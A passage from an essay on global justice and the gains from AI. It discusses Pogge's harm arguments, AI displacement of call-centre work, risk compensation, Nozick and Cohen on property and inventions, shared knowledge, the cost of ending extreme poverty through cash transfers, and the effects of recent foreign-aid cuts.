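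Joshua Cohen doubts that we know how great the harm is. Development economists also explain poverty by geography, natural resources and political culture, and he accuses Pogge of considering only two possibilities, that poor countries are responsible for their own poverty or that rich countries are. Pogge replies that the local causes of poverty often have foreign causes. He notes that until shortly before 1999, when an international convention against bribery took effect, most rich countries let their companies bribe foreign officials and even deduct the bribes from their taxes. Rich countries may therefore be partly responsible for a corrupt oil ministry. But if abolishing all such rules would have reduced poverty by a tenth, rich states are responsible for only that tenth. Economists disagree widely about the real fraction.

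Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland answer the sceptics by distinguishing six ways in which the global order might harm the poor. It seems a mistake to judge the world economy only as a whole. A doctor who saves a man's life and then steals his wallet has harmed him, although the man is better off than if they had never met. Likewise, the farmer in Mozambique may have gained from imported medicine and still have a complaint about a particular loan or trade rule.

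*Human Rights and Positive Duties* (2005) observes that even if rich states have harmed nobody, the reforms could be justified by a positive duty to help the poor, or simply by their good results. But Pogge would then have no special answer to people who would rather give to their old university than to the poor.

### When AI undercuts the lowest wage

AI would cause the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz fear largely by taking away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour. Suppose that the American insurer's call centre in the Philippines employs 2,000 people for 2,000 hours a year each, at a cost of $5 an hour, compared with $25 in Ohio. The country earns $20 million a year from the contract. If an AI service can do the same work for $2 an hour, low wages no longer give the insurer a reason to stay. By switching, it saves $12 million a year, while the AI company receives $8 million and the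 Philippines loses $20 million. Even if the workers accepted $2 an hour, they might not keep their jobs for long, because AI may become cheaper still. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that Korinek and Stiglitz do not regard such losses as inevitable and call for deliberate efforts to share the benefits.

Evidence about jobs so far is mixed. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews one study that linked exposure to AI with job growth in Europe before chatbots became common, and another that linked AI adoption with job losses in parts of the United States. A third found that workers took up chatbots quickly but that their pay and hours barely changed. AI assistance made customer-support staff more productive, especially the less experienced. That could protect call centres by making their staff more useful, or shrink them by reducing how many they need. The job studies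 are a poor guide to outsourced work, because a foreign client can end a contract without dismissing its own staff. Most of the data also predate the AI agents that companies were using in 2026.

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, judge such effects by the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which considers what people are able to do and be, not only how much money they have. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each. Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI makes these thresholds harder to reach for people already near or below them. Workers in customer service and data entry may lose their jobs in countries with weak safety nets. AI can also harm the people who help build it. Data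 workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexually abusive material to make ChatGPT safer.

One objection is that these jobs gave people an income they might not otherwise have had. Sahebi and Formosa reply that most of the benefits go to rich countries, that the work teaches few skills, and that AI may eventually take it over. The job and its loss can both count as harms if the baseline is decent work, even though the job may still be better than unemployment. Sahebi and Formosa admit that the thresholds are hard to locate. Their evidence shows that AI makes life harder for some poor people, but not how many it has pushed below a minimum.

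Suppose that a dismissed call-centre worker and her children used to live on $5 each a day and now live on $2. Whether she has suffered a harm depends on the comparison (the amounts are again invented):

| Baseline | Income per person per day on that baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her life just before the dismissal | $5 | She is $3 worse off |
| No dealings between rich and poor countries (Risse) | $1.50 | She is 50 cents better off |
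| A just world (the baseline that Patten finds in Pogge) | $8 | She is $6 worse off, but she was already $3 short |
| Feasible rules that prevent severe poverty (Pogge) | $3 | She is $1 worse off |

Risse's baseline is ambiguous because it depends on which dealings we imagine removing. Without any trade, the family would have $1.50 each, but with trade and without AI they would still have $5 each. Pogge's baseline supports only a claim to a minimum. If the worker found another job that brought in $3.50 for each family member, she would have lost 30 percent of her income, but Pogge would not count this as harm.

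A loss need not be an injustice, either. The call centre may once have taken its work from people in Ohio, and few would say that the Philippines had to compensate them. Pogge holds people responsible for rules whose effects they can foresee, but not for the remoter effects of their economic decisions, which nobody can trace or predict. On his view, the insurer and the AI company do the worker no injustice merely by signing a contract. Governments might do her an injustice if they knew that their trade, tax and patent rules would leave people like her destitute and they rejected workable rules that would not. They could agree, for instance, to use part of the tax on AI services to fund unemployment insurance in the countries that lose the work. A company that lobbied against such an agreement would share the responsibility.

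The Philippines may have little influence over those rules. Sahebi and Formosa argue that the United States, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, China in practice decide how the world regulates AI. That gives the governments with the most influence a duty to consider foreign workers, whether or not their own companies profit.

### Payment for bearing a risk

Even someone who loses no job to AI, such as the farmer in Mozambique, may have a complaint if AI puts him in danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, discuss machines that far exceed human intelligence and might cause human extinction. They argue that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of that risk, so fairness entitles her to a corresponding share of the benefits if things go well.

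Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, especially if nobody could compensate them after the harm occurred. A company that pollutes a river can usually pay damages later, but if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive them.

Suppose that an AI project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that $100 each would be fair payment for bearing the risk. The developers would owe $800 billion, whether the project earned $1 trillion or $20 trillion. This claim to compensation depends on the size of the risk, whereas a claim to a share of the profits would grow with them. Compensation would still be owed after people had enough to live on.

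A fair payment is hard to set. The farmer might accept $5 because he badly needs the money, while the shareholder in California might want $100,000. Paying people what they would accept would therefore give most of the money to the rich. Equal payments would avoid this, but the shareholder would still receive as much as the farmer, since extinction would kill them both. The argument explains why everyone has a claim, including people who contributed nothing to AI, but not why the poor should receive more than others.

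Developers could also reply that they have already compensated people through AI's benefits. If AI provided a cure for malaria, the farmer might gain far more than $100. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful work. But compensation does not make every risk acceptable. Giving a stranger $100, for example, does not justify playing Russian roulette with her life.

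### Sharing technology to repair unjust rules

The last of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments is based on unjust economic institutions and would apply even if AI harmed nobody. They hold that principles of justice apply to the world economy because it involves cooperation on a huge scale, relies on coercion, and shapes people's lives whether or not they agree to it. Statists would dispute that these features are enough to make full distributive justice apply. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the present order is unjust even by more modest standards, since about 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted. They blame, among other things, what Pogge calls the resource privilege, trade rules that protect industries in rich countries, and laws that let companies escape liability for what they do abroad.

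Gabriel and Kasirzadeh adopt the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that everyone who helps sustain an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, and that more powerful participants may bear more of that responsibility. They argue that rich states have the first duty, but that developers of advanced technology have one too, because these developers benefit from the unjust rules and can act when governments do not.

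How much this requires depends on which of these reasons we rely on. Sahebi and Formosa report that 37 of the 237 smelters and refiners in NVIDIA's supply chain get minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, in a region where mining has fuelled violent conflict. But raw minerals make up a small part of the price of an AI chip. If NVIDIA had to give up only what it gained from buying them too cheaply, it would probably keep nearly all of its profit.

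The power to help could justify a much larger contribution. The duty would still rest on injustice, but the amount a company owed would depend on its means rather than on its gains from the unjust rules. As with human rights, this would single out AI developers only for their technology.

Sharing technology may also leave the injustice in place. A free AI system that diagnosed illnesses could save many lives in the general's country while he went on selling the country's oil. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that technologists may also have a responsibility to help build fairer laws and institutions. An AI company might do more for the country's citizens by persuading its own government to stop recognising the general's sales than by giving them free software.

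## Secret forceps, a withheld medicine and what inventors may keep

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in births that often killed one or both. The family kept the invention secret for more than three generations. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, they hid the forceps in their medical bags and under the drapes during deliveries, so that only Chamberlens could offer the service. In 1723 Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had invented a similar device independently, demonstrated his in public. Within a decade forceps had become standard equipment.

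The Chamberlens knew their secret was worth money. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, recounts that Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 hoping to sell it. He tried to deliver a patient of the obstetrician François Mauriceau, but ruptured her uterus and killed her. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, quotes a letter reporting that a later resident of the family's old house in Essex found forceps behind a trapdoor, along with a petition to the House of Commons. The petitioner lamented how many deaths ignorant midwives caused, and hinted that he would reveal his method for money.

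The carmaker Volvo, by contrast, shared the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin designed in 1959. It took out an "open" patent, which let other manufacturers use the design for free. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* puts the number of people saved at a million or more. Volvo may have given up less than it seems, though. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, another kind of three-point belt already existed, so Bohlin could not be sure of getting a patent. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision to share the design around 1963, and Volvo concedes that most customers and rival carmakers took years to appreciate the belt.

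Most people would condemn the Chamberlens, but it is harder to say what injustice they did. A woman who died in labour in 1650 would also have died if the family had never existed. Her need was desperate and only they could meet it, which may be enough for a claim based on human rights. That claim would entitle her to a safe delivery, but not to part of the family's fortune.

### The researcher who will not sell

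The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, gives the best-known defence of an inventor who refuses to share. On his entitlement theory, people justly own only what they acquired justly from nature, received from a previous just owner by sale or gift, or were given as compensation for a past injustice. Anyone's needs and the owner's wealth make no difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick thinks a legitimate state may only protect life, liberty, property and contracts. It therefore may not tax an inventor to help the poor, although Nozick does not deny that the inventor ought to help them.

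Nozick does limit what people can acquire. John Locke had argued that someone who takes land or water from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick's weaker version, the Lockean proviso, bars a person from becoming the permanent owner of an unowned thing if this makes others worse off because they can no longer use it freely, unless she compensates them. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

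Suppose a medical researcher makes a drug from chemicals that anyone can buy. It cures a serious disease, and she refuses to sell it except on her own terms. Nozick thinks she satisfies the proviso. Patients can still get the chemicals, and without her there would be no drug, whereas the desert travellers would have had the water if nobody had claimed it. He compares her to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. The surgeon eats ordinary food to keep up his strength, but that does not oblige him to operate.

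An AI developer can defend itself in much the same way. When it copies a public web page to train a model, everyone else can still read the page. Chips are scarcer than the researcher's chemicals, and Nozick says buying up the whole supply of something can violate the proviso just as taking it from nature can. But chips exist only because someone manufactured them, so a company that bought most of them would probably not push anyone below Nozick's baseline, which he calls very low. On this view, a company could keep a cure for malaria to itself without doing the farmer in Mozambique any injustice.

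### When somebody else would have found it

Nozick accepts a limit on patents because they stop other people from making an invention even if they thought of it themselves. He holds that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their own versions. But once an invention is known, hardly anyone will try to reinvent it, and it would be hard to prove that someone had. Nozick therefore suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as others would have needed to make the discovery if they had never heard of it.

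The limit can allow a long patent. Palfijn revealed his forceps about a century after the Chamberlens invented theirs, so on that evidence a patent could have lasted a hundred years. AI companies would get much less time if their rivals are only months behind. If a company earns 90 billion dollars a year from a patented method that a rival would have discovered eight months later, the exclusive right would cover about 60 billion dollars of earnings, and then anyone could use the method.

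Eight months might be too short, because rivals learn a lot from seeing that something works. Nozick's test depends on how long they would have taken without that help, which nobody can observe. The limit also has no effect on a company that keeps its methods secret, as the Chamberlens did, since a secret does not stop anyone from making the same discovery. When a patent expires, competition may bring prices down, but the company keeps what it has earned. Poor people gain only if they can afford the cheaper product. So even a very short patent gives them neither a floor claim nor a share claim.

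Some libertarians would not grant the patent at all. Otto Lehto observes that libertarians still disagree about whether their theory supports or excludes intellectual property (article abstract in C4SIF's *Nozick on Intellectual Property*, 2026). If the theory excludes it, the researcher may lock up her pills but may not stop a chemist who has analysed one from making more.

### Cohen's two farmers

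G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, argues that Nozick makes the proviso too easy to satisfy. Cohen, a socialist philosopher whom Nozick's book had unsettled, imagines two people, A and B, who live off land that nobody owns. A takes so much of it that B can survive only by working for A. A organises the work well, and both end up with more wheat than before. The numbers in this version are invented:

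| Who takes the land | Bushels for A | Bushels for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| A | 16 | 11 |
| B, if B organises as well as A | 11 | 16 |
| B, if B organises better than A | 17 | 20 |

Nozick compares only the first two rows and concludes that B has no complaint, because B has 11 bushels instead of 10. But B could have taken the land and had 16, and may have held back out of consideration for A. If B is the better organiser, A's claim leaves both poorer than they could have been. B might also be the only one who can organise anything, and do it for A in return for the same 11 bushels. A would then gain 6 bushels merely by having claimed the land first.

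Cohen also thinks Nozick has assumed that the land starts out unowned and that anyone may take it. If A and B owned it jointly from the beginning, A would need B's permission to take any of it, and B could demand much more than one extra bushel in return.

These objections are serious for Nozick's account of land, but weaker against his example of the medical researcher. Cohen concedes in a note that the researcher satisfies even Locke's stricter proviso, because she uses up only what others have in abundance. The patients cannot object that they would have made the drug if she had not made it first. They can object once somebody else would have made it, but Nozick's limit on patents already allows for that. He seems to make a wider comparison for inventions than for land, and it is not clear why B should not benefit from it too.

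The researcher also faces a problem about what exactly she owns. Nozick's theory gets much of its appeal from the idea of self-ownership, that people have the same rights over themselves as a slaveholder claims over a slave. Cohen, who wants more equality than Nozick, admits that this idea is hard to give up. Suppose eye transplants were easy, and the state held a lottery to choose which people with two good eyes must give one to a blind person. Many egalitarians would object, even though having good eyes is pure luck.

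Self-ownership explains why nobody may force the researcher to work in the laboratory, but not why she may stop a stranger on another continent from mixing the same chemicals in his own kitchen. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make this point against inventors who claim the exclusive benefit of a technology. A property right imposes a duty on everybody else, so its defenders have to explain how one person's labour can bind billions of people who never agreed to it. They can answer that there would be fewer drugs without patents. That is a good reason to have patents, but it appeals to their benefits for everyone, so lawmakers could also attach conditions to them for everyone's benefit.

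### Inherited knowledge

So far this section has treated the inventor as the person who made the invention. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh challenge that description in the fourth of their five arguments. They call the world's stock of theories, data and methods the "global tree of knowledge", and argue that every new technology grows out of it. Modern AI, for example, relies on the binary logic of Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole, who died long before anyone built an electronic computer. Senator Bernie Sanders similarly appeals to collective knowledge to support a public AI wealth fund.

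In one version of the argument, science is a practice with a common purpose that has lasted for generations, and its participants expect anyone who uses the stock of knowledge to add to it. Developers should therefore at least publish ideas that could benefit humanity. If publication would be dangerous, as it may be with some AI research, they can provide useful services instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think developers should also invest some of their returns in education and health, partly because many people who could have become inventors grow up too poor to do so.

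Nozick had already attacked arguments of this kind in an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. He imagines a neighbourhood where 364 other adults set up a public address system and each take a day to broadcast music and funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you need not give up a day when your turn comes, since you may never have thought the entertainment worth a day of your time. Likewise, someone who throws books into people's houses cannot send them a bill. We all benefit from language and institutions that long-forgotten people created, but Nozick denies that this leaves us with "a general floating debt" that present-day society can collect.

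Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike someone who has books thrown through their window, do not benefit passively. The developers collected enormous amounts of text and built a business on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also note that Nozick is objecting to enforcement. Even if nobody may force you to take your turn at the microphone, refusing could still be unfair.

The reply answers the example of the neighbours' broadcasts, but it implies too much when applied to old knowledge. An engineer who designs a bridge with algebra uses it actively and for profit, yet hardly anyone thinks she owes humanity a royalty. Her calculations leave as much algebra for others as there was before. It is also unclear why the farmer in Mozambique should collect a debt to Leibniz. The farmer is Leibniz's heir only in the sense that everyone is, including the shareholder in California.

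If we all inherit the same knowledge, we can fairly object when someone tries to stop others from using it. A company would be taking something from the rest of us if it patented a basic piece of mathematics, or lobbied to stop others from training models on public documents that it had used itself. This objection supports a claim to keep using the knowledge. A claim on the company's profits also requires that science be a joint enterprise whose gains belong partly to its members, and someone who merely inherited scientific knowledge could reasonably deny having joined.

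And if the duty is a matter of fairness that nobody may enforce, a government could not appeal to it to justify a tax.

### Present contributions

The other version of the argument concerns people who are contributing now. A leading AI company depends on teachers, power-station workers, miners, taxpayers who fund universities, and people who write online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and that those who contribute more should generally get more. They acknowledge that companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but doubt that these payments are fair to everyone.

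What a contributor is owed depends heavily on whether they were paid. A miner who sold his labour for too little is owed a fair wage, not a part of the profits. But if a Norwegian translator has put thirty years of her work on a public website, and a company copies it to train a translation model without asking her, she has a share claim. She had no chance to name a price, and she might have demanded a royalty, which would rise with the company's sales.

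The company owes the translator something because it made its gain partly out of her work. Her claim does not depend on need, so she would still have it if she lived very comfortably or if extreme poverty disappeared. Nor does it depend on affluence, because an heir to an oil fortune who never used her translations owes her nothing. Singer's principle, by contrast, would not require anyone to give her anything if she lived comfortably.

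For the same reason, the argument does not favour the poor. Most people without internet access have presumably written little that any company used. A professor in Oslo or Boston has probably contributed far more to AI than the farmer. If payments followed contributions closely, they might widen the gap between rich and poor.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider people who may have contributed nothing, such as fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. They argue that nobody can trace each contribution, and that since so many people have contributed, the best practical way to repay them is to make sure everyone benefits. For children, they return to inherited knowledge and the future need for healthy and educated people.

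This is sensible as a way of paying. If a bank has overcharged most of its customers and lost the records, it may do best to refund them all. But a customer who was never overcharged would just be lucky to get a refund, and he could not insist on it if the records turned up. Similarly, an islander whose community has had no dealings with the rest of the world would receive money because we cannot sort contributors from others, not because the company owed it to her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly concede this, allowing that the argument may not be fully universal unless humanity also owns natural resources in common.

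### Owning the earth in common

Everything people own was once part of something nobody owned. Cohen takes this point from the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who observed that nobody can make an object from nothing. The researcher's pills were once minerals and plants, and a chip was once sand. If all people have an equal claim to these materials, whoever uses them owes something to everyone else, including people who have never contributed to anything.

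Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth is the common property of the human race. Steiner accepts self-ownership but gives everyone an equal claim to natural resources, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list him among the defenders of a global resource trust. The islander's claim would then be as good as anyone's, regardless of her poverty or the company's wealth.

But this claim may be worth very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minerals, land and other natural resources an AI company uses in a year are worth 2 billion dollars in their raw state. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 25 cents each. As with Pogge's dividend, the payment would not rise with the company's profits.

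Common owners could get more if each had a veto. Under the joint ownership that Cohen describes, the islander could block copper mining until she received a large part of the profits. But so could each of the other 8 billion owners, and then nobody could do anything. Cohen himself points out that joint ownership would leave little of self-ownership, because people can hardly act without using some part of the world.

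Some accounts of common ownership also do not support a claim to a share. Risse counts humanity's collective ownership of the earth among his grounds of justice, but he takes it to guarantee people an opportunity to meet their basic needs, which is closer to a floor claim. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a later contribution to the debate about Locke's proviso, compares each act of taking with a world in which the taker never existed, and concludes that nobody has ever come to own any natural resource. If so, the company does not own its copper, but the islander does not own part of it either, and it is hard to see how she could charge rent.

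### What the Pope adds

Catholic teaching has a related principle, the universal destination of goods, which holds that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, so private property is legitimate but always subordinate to everyone's use of those goods. In his 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He writes that when a few people control these without adequate sharing and access, the resulting imbalance contradicts the purpose for which goods exist.

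The extension would fill the gap in Steiner's theory. A share in raw copper is worth cents, but if algorithms and data are also meant for everyone, the claim covers the things that make AI valuable. This is also the step that most needs defending, because particular people wrote the algorithms, often at great expense, whereas nobody made the copper. A believer can say that human talent is a gift too. Someone who does not share the Pope's faith will probably have to rely on the argument from knowledge, despite its difficulties.

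In the encyclical, Leo appeals to need as well as common entitlement, repeating Pope Francis's phrase that solidarity means "to restore to the poor what belongs to them". In the passage on patents and data, he asks for sharing and access, which a company might provide through cheap services while keeping most of its profits.

Gardels, in *Pope Leo*, reads the document as supporting "universal basic capital", under which everyone would own some of the assets that produce wealth. The passages he quotes say that growth must include the poor from the outset and that justice concerns every phase of economic activity. But the measures they name are taxes, social protection and industrial policy, and governments could adopt any of those without giving anyone a share in an AI company.

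### How large a share?

Even if other people helped to make the gains from AI and deserve part of them, there is no obvious way to work out how large that part is. An AI model needs chips, engineers and inherited mathematics. The model could not exist without all three, so the whole gain could be credited to each, and the credits would add up to 300 percent. Equal shares would depend on how the contributions are counted. Each would get a third, or a quarter if computer science were counted as a separate inheritance from mathematics.

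Nozick's test for patents suggests another method, crediting the company only with the difference it made. If a model will produce gains of 1 trillion dollars a year for ten years, and a rival would have built an equivalent one eight months later, the company has added about 670 billion dollars, or 7 percent of the total, because the rest would have come without it. Nozick, a libertarian, used the test only to set the length of a patent and would reject this use of it.

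The method also fails when several companies are close together. If five would have finished within a week of each other, each made almost no difference, yet there would be no model if none of the five had tried. They could fairly object that a rule crediting each of them with nothing leaves out what they did together. The same is true of the other contributors. The translator's website makes no measurable difference to a model trained on millions of others, but the company needs the websites as a group.

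Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim doesn't specify what fraction of the gains should be shared. They think the amount depends on the size of the benefit, what various people contributed, unmet needs and whether governments are doing their part. They accept that inventors may deserve more than others and that investors need a return to keep funding research, but they reject an inventor's claim to the whole benefit. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights likewise protects authors' interests. A levy of either 5 or 50 percent on extreme gains would be compatible with these views. Even if contributors agree that they are owed a share, a legislature or treaty would still have to set its size.

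## What foreign aid and cash transfers show about cost and compliance

Economists can estimate what it would cost to give everyone a minimum, even though nobody can calculate exactly what share of AI's gains contributors deserve. The history of foreign aid also shows what rich countries do when they can afford to provide that minimum. Aid therefore tests two common assumptions about AI wealth: that the rich can secure subsistence for others at modest cost, and that they will do so once they are rich enough.

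### The price of a floor

The best recent estimate comes from *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), by Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and two other economists. They calculated the annual cost of using cash transfers to cut the poverty rate to 1 percent in each of 34 countries, which together are home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people. They mostly used the World Bank's previous poverty line of $2.15 a day.

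If officials knew how much every household consumed, they could pay each poor household just enough to reach the poverty line. That would cost $52 billion a year in the 34 countries. But household surveys typically cover at most one person in 10,000, and people would have reason to understate their consumption if payments depended on it. Officials therefore have to rely on things they can check, such as what a house is made of. Suppose two families have the same kind of thatched roof, but one lives on $1.50 per person a day and the other on $2.50. An official who knew this would pay the first family 65 cents per person a day and the second nothing. An official who sees only the roofs must pay both families 65 cents per person or leave the first one poor.

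Sahoo and colleagues trained a statistical model on 60 percent of the surveyed households and tested it on the rest. The model estimates how much consumption varies among households that look alike, and sets a payment that lifts all but a small fraction of them to the $2.15 poverty line. This fraction is the same for every group that receives money. If it is 2 percent, and 98 percent of families with thatched roofs and no livestock have at least $1.20 per person, every family in that group gets 95 cents per person. Most of them need less, but a smaller payment would leave more than 2 percent below the line.

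| How officials set payments in the 34 countries | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information about every household | $52 billion |
| Payments that vary with characteristics officials can check | $211 billion |
| One fixed payment per country, for eligible households only | about $293 billion |
| One fixed payment per country, for everybody | about $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day for everybody | about $1,100 billion |

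The realistic scheme costs four times as much as perfect targeting. In individual countries, the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 14.7. It is low where nearly everyone is poor, because little money goes to people who don't need it, and high where officials have to find a few poor families among many who are better off.

Sahoo and colleagues estimate a global cost of 304 billion dollars a year. That is 0.28 percent of world output, or 0.47 percent of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The world spends about eight times as much on alcohol. An earlier version based on 23 countries (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues 2025) estimated roughly 0.3 percent, so adding countries hardly changed the result. Using the present poverty line of 3 dollars a day raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 percent. If the global cost rose in proportion, it would be about 500 billion dollars a year,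 a little under half a percent of world output.

If people in OECD countries paid in proportion to their incomes, a teacher earning 60,000 dollars would owe about 280 dollars a year for the lower line and about 460 for the higher one. That is a modest sacrifice even by the standards of Singer's critics. Poor countries could not fund most of the scheme themselves, since it would cost them 16 percent of their output on average. A legal right to subsistence that people can claim only against their own government may therefore do little where it is needed most.

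The estimate covers only what is technically possible. Donors would have to add the money to existing aid rather than divert it from clinics and schools. The surveys for Sudan and Yemen date from 2009 and 2014, so they provide little information about who is poor there after years of war or whether anyone could deliver the cash. Administrative costs are a smaller concern, because registering a household usually costs 1 to 3 dollars and payment firms charge up to about 3 percent.

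### A thousand dollars in Kenya

Sahoo and colleagues assume only that giving someone a dollar makes that person a dollar richer. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which transfers had further effects. The charity GiveDirectly gave 1,000 dollars each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part. In the chosen villages, the roughly one third of households with thatched roofs qualified and received the money in three instalments over eight months. Each household's transfer equalled three quarters of a recipient household's usual annual spending, and the transfers together equalled 15 percent of the villages' annual output.

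Dennis Egger and colleagues measured the economic effects about a year and a half later. Recipients consumed more, ate better and owned more. Local firms and households that had received nothing also gained, because recipients spent much of their money nearby. For every dollar GiveDirectly sent, the local economy grew by about $2.50, while prices hardly rose.

Walker and colleagues later collected records of more than 100,000 births. Among recipient families with a pregnancy during the payment period, 19 fewer babies per thousand died before their first birthday, a fall of 48 percent. Deaths before age five fell by 45 percent. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked 24 fewer hours a week. The improvement was greatest in families where the pregnancy had begun before they knew about the money, so healthier women choosing to have children cannot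 explain it. Deaths tended to fall most in families whose consumption rose least, probably because the women rested instead of earning, and a poverty rate based on consumption would not reflect that benefit.

The effect disappeared quickly when the money arrived more than three months before or after a birth. A permanent scheme would avoid this problem, because every pregnancy would fall within the payment period, but smaller regular payments might not cover a hospital bill the way a lump sum does. There is little comparable evidence from elsewhere. In a trial in Rwanda, 2 children died in the group that received cash and 13 in the group that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

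A trial in one region also cannot show what would happen if donors paid hundreds of millions of people indefinitely. Kenyan villagers could buy roofing sheets from towns where nobody had received anything, but a national scheme would raise demand everywhere at once, so prices might rise more. Converting so many dollars could also strengthen the local currency, which would make exports more expensive and each donated dollar worth less. Economists disagree about how much the currency would strengthen. One estimate that Sahoo and colleagues cite implies a rise of about 1.5 percent for an inflow worth 1 percent of output, while another, scaled up from smaller flows, implies about 11 percent. People who expect payments every year might also keep a thatched roof to qualify.

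The multiplier of 2.5 does not mean that ending poverty would cost only two fifths as much, because much of the extra income may go to shopkeepers and others above the poverty line. In Kenya, recipients who were already somewhat better off also gained more from their transfers than the poorest did.

### Half a century of the 0.7 percent target

In October 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to do their best to raise official aid to 0.7 percent of national product by the middle of the decade. Most donors accepted the figure, at least as a long-term aim, but the United States never did. In 2003 rich countries were giving 0.25 percent. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from its 34 donor countries at 174.3 billion dollars, or 0.26 percent of their national income. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark gave more than 0.7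 percent. If all 34 had met the target, they would have given roughly 295 billion dollars more in 2025, nearly enough to pay for the 304-billion-dollar scheme.

Much official aid does not go to the poorest people. Donors spent 23 billion dollars of it on refugees within their own borders. If money from EU institutions is included, Ukraine received more than all of sub-Saharan Africa. Ukraine's needs were real, but anyone who used total aid to measure the effort to secure subsistence would overestimate that effort.

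Aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, even though the donors' economies grew by 1.7 percent. The United States cut its aid by more than half, which accounted for three quarters of the fall. In 2020, aid rose by 4 percent although the pandemic had shrunk the donors' economies by about as much. Political decisions seem to have mattered much more than income, at least over these few years.

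The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by a further 6.9 percent in 2026, to 0.23 percent of donors' national income, and reach 0.21 percent by 2028. If donors kept giving the same share of income as in 2025, aid would grow by 1.4 percent in 2026. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* predicts deeper cuts, partly because the OECD's previous forecast was too optimistic.

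### How many people will die

Health is losing more aid than any other sector. The OECD expects health aid to fall by 29 to 46 percent from 2024 to 2026, and funding for malaria control to fall by up to 60 percent. Mozambique relies heavily on foreign money for health care, so the farmer there may lose a clinic as well as any chance of a cash transfer.

Barreix Sibils, Anderle and colleagues (2026), in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, project more than 7.9 million additional deaths by 2030 in 59 poorer countries if cuts to development assistance continue. They compared death rates at different levels of aid for health, other social services and emergencies between 2002 and 2021, adjusting for income, war, schooling, water supply and other differences. Death rates were 24 percent lower with more than about 52 dollars of such aid per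 person a year than with less than about 12 dollars, and 33 percent lower among children under five.

*Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) covers 93 countries and projects 9.4 million extra deaths if aid keeps declining as it has, or 22.6 million if donors cut it much more severely. ISGlobal, a health institute in Barcelona whose researchers worked on the study, considers the lower figure closer to the current path. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* projects about 14 million deaths by 2030, another widely quoted figure, if the United States dismantles its aid programmes almost completely.

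These figures overlap, so we cannot add them together. They also support one another less than they seem to, because the same research group produced all three with similar methods. The researchers had to assume that aid caused the lower death rates, but if donors tend to give more to health ministries that are already improving, the ministries are partly responsible. The forecasts also assume that losing aid raises death rates about as much as receiving it lowered them. The increase may be larger if clinics close overnight, or smaller if governments take over their costs.

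But other researchers also find large effects. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* reports that the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, expects 1.6 million deaths a year from the American cuts alone. Brooke Nichols of Boston University estimated that cuts to American health programmes had killed more than 787,000 people by early 2026. The exact toll is very uncertain, but it is hard to believe it will be small.

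### What people in rich countries say they would accept

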